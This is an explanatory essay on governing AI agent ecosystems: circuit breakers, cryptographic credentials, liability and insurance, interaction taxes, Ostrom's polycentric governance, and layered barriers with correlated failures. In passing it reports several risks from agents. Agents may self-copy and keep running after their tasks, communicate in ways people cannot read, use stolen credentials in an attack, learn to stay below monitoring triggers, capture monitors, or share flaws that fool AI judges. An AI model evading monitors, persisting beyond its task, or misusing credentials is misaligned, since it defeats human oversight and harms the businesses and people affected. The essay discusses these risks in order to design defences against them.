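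The best-known warning about trading halts comes from China in January 2016. BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, describes a new rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent move and closed the market after a 7 per cent move. The rule closed the market twice in its first week, the second time within half an hour of the start of trading. The regulator suspended it that evening, saying it had amplified volatility. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, also found that the halts failed to stabilise prices. Only two percentage points separated a pause from a closure, so sellers had good reason to hurry when trading resumed. In the United States, the gap between the first pause and a closure is 13 points.

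The evidence from the four American halts of March 2020 is more encouraging. The WFE, the trade association for stock exchanges, found that traders held back just before those halts and that prices became more stable afterwards. Its members run circuit breakers and have an interest in defending them, but the contrast with China also suggests that the choice of thresholds matters. Even well-chosen halts have drawbacks. Winkelmann and Yao (2026) find in *Breaking news* that simple halting rules can keep E-mini prices from reflecting important news as it arrives, and that prices then tend to overshoot.

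### Limits and credentials for AI agents

A similar safeguard for an AI agent would limit how much it can do before somebody checks on it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends fixed limits on how often an agent acts, how often it uses its tools and how much it spends in total. Reid and colleagues accept that the right thresholds are hard to find.

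Limits on individual agents can miss problems that arise between them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes circuit breakers that respond to group behaviour, such as a sudden increase in transactions. The operator of a marketplace for agents would first slow particular agents or charge them more, and would pause all non-essential activity only if that failed.

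Tomašev and his colleagues at Google DeepMind would keep the exact triggers secret so that agents could not learn to stay just below them. Secrecy might also weaken the magnet effect, because nobody can rush to act before a threshold is reached if they don't know where it is. But honest companies could not plan for a halt, and might suspect the operator of favouring their competitors.

Any limit on an owner requires knowing which agents belong to that owner. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could trace them to only about 17,000 people. With an average of 88 agents per person, a limit of $1,000 a day for each agent would let the average owner spend $88,000 a day.

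Tomašev and colleagues want every agent to have a cryptographic identifier that other agents cannot forge. A central directory would link each identifier to a verified legal owner, and an agent created by another agent would be linked to the same owner. Businesses could check an agent's credential before dealing with it, and the issuer could revoke the credential, much as a bank cancels a stolen card. Revocation would shut the agent out of every business that checked, even if nobody knew which machine it was running on.

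Payment companies have begun to build part of such a system. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent made a purchase for the cardholder. A bank that can recognise agents' payments can decline them without blocking the customer's own purchases.

Revocation is harder on the open internet because, as Reid and colleagues explain, without a central provider nobody can reliably tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this problem, but a long-running agent must keep renewing them, so a failure at the issuer could stop harmless agents too. An agent might also use a stolen credential, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Businesses that don't check credentials would still deal with a banned agent, just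 as Tornado Cash transactions continued because only some of Ethereum's participants refused them.

### When nobody can set the rules

Reid and colleagues divide systems of agents by how much common authority the agents are under. In some systems, one organisation owns all the agents and can stop them. In others, several organisations accept shared rules, as sellers do in an online marketplace whose operator can suspend them. In an "open environment", agents deal with strangers on public networks and have no common rules.

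Reid and colleagues describe a risk factor in open environments that they call the "absence of convening authority", meaning that no central party is entitled to require identification, enforce a shutdown or set other rules for all agents. They connect this with the lack of a credential issuer, agents that copy themselves and keep running after their task has ended, and communication between agents that people gradually become unable to read. Safeguards exist only where volunteers build them, so some agents will always be left uncovered.

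The difference matters because shared rules can solve problems that individual restraint cannot. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment called GovSim, in which AI agents shared a simulated fishery, pasture or similar resource. With neutral instructions, they usually exhausted it quickly, although they could have used it sustainably. If one agent's owner told it to take less, that would mostly leave more for the others. A marketplace operator could instead ration the resource or charge for it.

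Agents can also cause trouble by making the same reasonable decision at the same time. Suppose one energy supplier cuts its price slightly, and millions of customers' agents switch to it within seconds. The supplier raises its price to cope with the demand, and all the agents leave for the next-cheapest company, which then raises its price too. Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the transaction, which would slow the cycle and give suppliers time to respond.

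Tomašev and colleagues worry about groups of AI agents with greater abilities than any of their members. In their "patchwork" hypothesis, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task people routinely do) first appears as a network of specialised agents. For example, one agent might collect company filings for a financial report, another extract the figures and a third analyse them. No developer would have made the combined system, so none could test it before release or withdraw it.

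Tomašev and colleagues focus on the market where AI agents trade. This market would be a sandbox, a controlled environment with monitored connections to the internet, banks and infrastructure. Each agent would have to meet minimum safety standards to enter. Monitors would look for clusters of agents that had begun to work as a stable unit, and outside regulators would assign legal responsibility. Most of this does not exist yet, and they present it as a research programme.

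The sandbox works only if owners keep their agents inside it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which develops the same idea, points out that a completely open, unplanned sandbox would be no different from letting agents take part in the ordinary economy. Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay extra for certified agents, but *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) warns that less regulated agents may attract those customers instead. It acknowledges that its own design for an agent economy does not model this competition.

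Voluntary standards have sometimes spread almost everywhere. Reid and colleagues cite Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that issues the certificates websites need for encrypted connections. It made certificates free and automatic, and encryption became nearly universal. Browser makers helped by warning users about unencrypted sites, which put websites that refused at a disadvantage. Banks, cloud companies and email providers could put similar pressure on the owners of unidentified agents. But a dangerous agent could still have a valid identity, just as a fraudulent website can get a certificate.

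Halting agents on many platforms at once would require more cooperation than issuing credentials would. According to Reid and colleagues, no standards body has brought the operators together to plan such a halt, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone's business. A law could provide that protection without creating a central switch. The shared directories and monitoring systems would still be attractive targets, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people or the agents themselves might capture them.

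### Making the activity less profitable

These controls all apply to agents that have a reason to evade them, but governments can also weaken that reason. In the earlier example of ten firms, each firm gains 2 by continuing, although the other nine lose a total of 9 as a result.

| Measure | When all ten firms would stop | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Each expects to pay for more than 22 per cent of the harm it does to others | Proof of who caused the harm | The firm cannot pay, or nobody is left to sue |
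| Charge | Continuing costs each firm more than 2 | A way to measure the activity | The charge is too low, so firms pay it and continue |
| Cap | The limit falls to zero | A reliable count of who is active | Firms hide their activity or move abroad |
| Agreement | All ten make binding promises | Monitoring and a penalty for breaking the promise | Firms cheat, newcomers ignore it, or competition law forbids it |

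Liability lets a regulator leave the choice of precautions to the firm, which usually understands its product better than the regulator does. But a court has to connect the harm to someone. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a group of agents somewhat like a company, which can be liable as a whole even if no single employee was responsible. This would help when the agents form a recognisable group. But Reid and colleagues point out that some harms come from many individually reasonable actions, and there may be no decisive contributor to sue.

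Liability also weakens as the possible harm grows. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $500 million.

Compulsory insurance would make the company pay before any disaster. Tomašev and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for riskier agents and refuse to cover those without adequate controls. But an insurer can also go bankrupt, and it has no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Insurance is therefore more promising for frequent, moderate harms than for an event that could kill most of humanity.

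Tomašev and colleagues propose a tiny tax on every interaction between agents, which could be charged without identifying a victim or a culprit. At a tenth of a cent per interaction, someone whose agent sent 100 messages a day would pay 10 cents a day, while a fraudster who contacted 10 million agents would pay $10,000. This could make spam unprofitable, but it would hardly deter a criminal who expected a $1 million ransom.

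Where harm rises sharply beyond a certain level, a cap is generally safer than a charge. The economist Martin Weitzman explained in 1974 that if officials set a charge slightly too low, firms may produce far more than intended. The Montreal Protocol relied on falling caps, which suited chemicals that factories produced by the tonne. AI is harder to cap because nobody knows which quantity to limit or where the danger begins. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for signs such as a group of agents monopolising computing power, creating new agents unusually fast or suddenly improving at test tasks. The operator could then isolate the group and restrict its resources.

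An agreement among competitors might be quicker than a new law, but it could be illegal. The US Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to delay products looks much like a cartel agreement. In 1978, a professional society of engineers argued before the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Companies that agreed to pause AI development could face the same objection, although they are much freer to share technical safety standards.

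Competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler, in technical meetings, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Software can also keep prices high without any meeting. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that found profit margins rose by roughly 36 per cent where two or three competitors had adopted pricing algorithms.

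A general exemption for anything companies called a safety agreement would therefore be easy to abuse. Legislators could instead authorise a specific agreement, with published terms, outside monitoring and an end date, or make the pause compulsory. US companies can usually lobby together for such a law without breaking competition rules, but the law would not cover foreign competitors.

### Reducing what a failure can destroy

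Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas (2018) argue in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* that research on existential risk has focused too much on hazards, the events or agents that might destroy humanity. Researchers who study ordinary disasters also examine vulnerability, the weaknesses that make a society likely to succumb, and exposure, the extent to which a hazard can reach those weaknesses. An earthquake kills fewer people if buildings are strong or if fewer people live nearby. The title's "boring" apocalypses are slow or mundane failures that attract little attention because they have no dramatic cause.

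Their argument implies that governments can reduce the harm from hazards they cannot identify or stop. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each year of a cyberattack that would reach half of a country's hospitals and disable half of those it reached. On average, the attacks would disable 5 per cent of hospitals each year. Governments could halve that figure by separating hospital networks so that an attack reached only a quarter of them, or by preparing hospitals so that an attack disabled only a quarter of those it reached. Doing both would reduce the figure to 1.25 per cent, and neither measure depends on knowing who the attacker is.

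Companies can prepare for attacks that spread through their networks by keeping offline copies of essential data. The shipping company Maersk had such a copy only by chance. In June 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya spread through its worldwide network and wiped nearly every copy of the database that controlled access to its computers. One copy in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack, and Maersk used it to rebuild thousands of servers in about ten days.

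Using several suppliers makes partial failures more common but total failure much rarer. If each supplier has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year, a country that relies on one has a 5 per cent chance of losing the whole service. With four, it has a 19 per cent chance of losing at least one, but about a 1 in 160,000 chance of losing them all.

Manual work can keep operations running while engineers repair a system. When ransomware hit the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in March 2019, employees ran some plants by hand with printed instructions, and retired workers came back to help. The company refused to pay the ransom and restored its data from backups, but the attack cost it tens of millions of dollars. In twenty years, a heavily automated company might have no retired workers who know how to run its plants by hand.

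Liu, Lauta and Maas's approach is particularly relevant to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which society collapses because repairs fall behind damage. It is less helpful against a hazard that keeps growing or adapts to each defence. Stronger hospitals, for example, would not have protected people from the companies in Critch's story, which eventually used up the oxygen. Kulveit and colleagues argue that dependence on AI is itself the vulnerability and that competition pushes firms to become more dependent, so governments would probably have to require human fallbacks.

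### Many centres of authority

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people can manage a shared resource without a central ruler. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishermen had fought over the best places to set their nets. They made a list of sites and began drawing lots for them every September. Each day until January, every boat moved one site east, and after that one site west each day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. Cheating was easy to detect, because a fisherman who arrived at a good site on his day would find the intruder there.

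Long-lasting arrangements of this kind tended to have clear membership, rules that suited local conditions, and users who could help change those rules. The users, or people answerable to them, did the monitoring, and penalties began small and grew with repeated offences. For larger resources, Ostrom found several layers of organisation, each handling problems at its own scale. She and others called a system with many overlapping authorities "polycentric". Her research on American police forces also suggested that the best size for an organisation depends on its task. Small departments often patrolled at least as well as large ones, but one crime laboratory could usefully serve many departments.

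Ostrom applied the idea to climate change in 2010. She argued that cities, companies and countries should not wait for a complete global treaty, since many of their actions also brought local benefits and each could learn from the others' experiments. She recognised that polluters might move to places with weaker rules, and that some people would benefit from others' efforts without contributing.

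Several conditions that helped the fishermen of Alanya are missing from the worst AI risks. The fishermen saw one another every day, knew who belonged and could recover from a bad season. AI agents can act across borders in seconds under false identities. A small penalty for a first offence is useless if that offence does irreversible harm, and nobody can compare experiments if one failure kills everyone. Reid and colleagues also use "polycentric governance" to describe agents voluntarily adopting common standards. This is much weaker than the governance of Ostrom's fisheries and pastures, where users could punish rule-breakers.

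Whether many authorities help also depends on the task. If ten independent monitors each have a 30 per cent chance of noticing a dangerous system, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will notice it. But if 100 countries each have an independent 99 per cent chance of preventing the release of a dangerous model, the chance that all of them succeed is only 37 per cent, and one release may let everyone obtain a copy. Polycentric governance is therefore well suited to detecting danger, testing different rules and repairing damage, but poorly suited to preventing something that can happen if a single country permits it.

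Fraud, spam and the gradual replacement of human workers are closer to the problems Ostrom studied. They happen repeatedly, many people can observe them, and a country that chooses bad rules can often change them. Her approach could do much to reduce these harms even if it could not stop a superintelligence.

### When several barriers fail together

Tomašev and colleagues accept that no single measure is likely to be enough, so they propose several layers of protection whose failures are largely uncorrelated. If four layers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, all four will fail together in about one emergency in 10,000. A shared flaw that defeats all four in 1 per cent of emergencies would make joint failure about 100 times more frequent.

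AI agents are likely to share flaws. Reid and colleagues expect agents from different companies to rely on the same few commercial models, often without their owners knowing which models the other agents use. If the monitor and the AI judge that settles disputes also run on one of those models, a trick that fools the agent might fool them too. Human reviewers would be a more independent check, but a large group of agents could send them more requests than they could read.

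Protective software can itself be a flaw that many systems share. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at hospitals, airlines and banks that had each chosen its software to protect themselves. Technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand.

A weaker barrier can therefore be more valuable than a stronger one if it fails for different reasons from the others. Suppose an operator replaces one of the four barriers with a spending limit at a bank, which the shared flaw cannot affect. Even if the spending limit fails 20 per cent of the time, twice as often as the barrier it replaced, all four barriers would fail together only about once in 450 emergencies.
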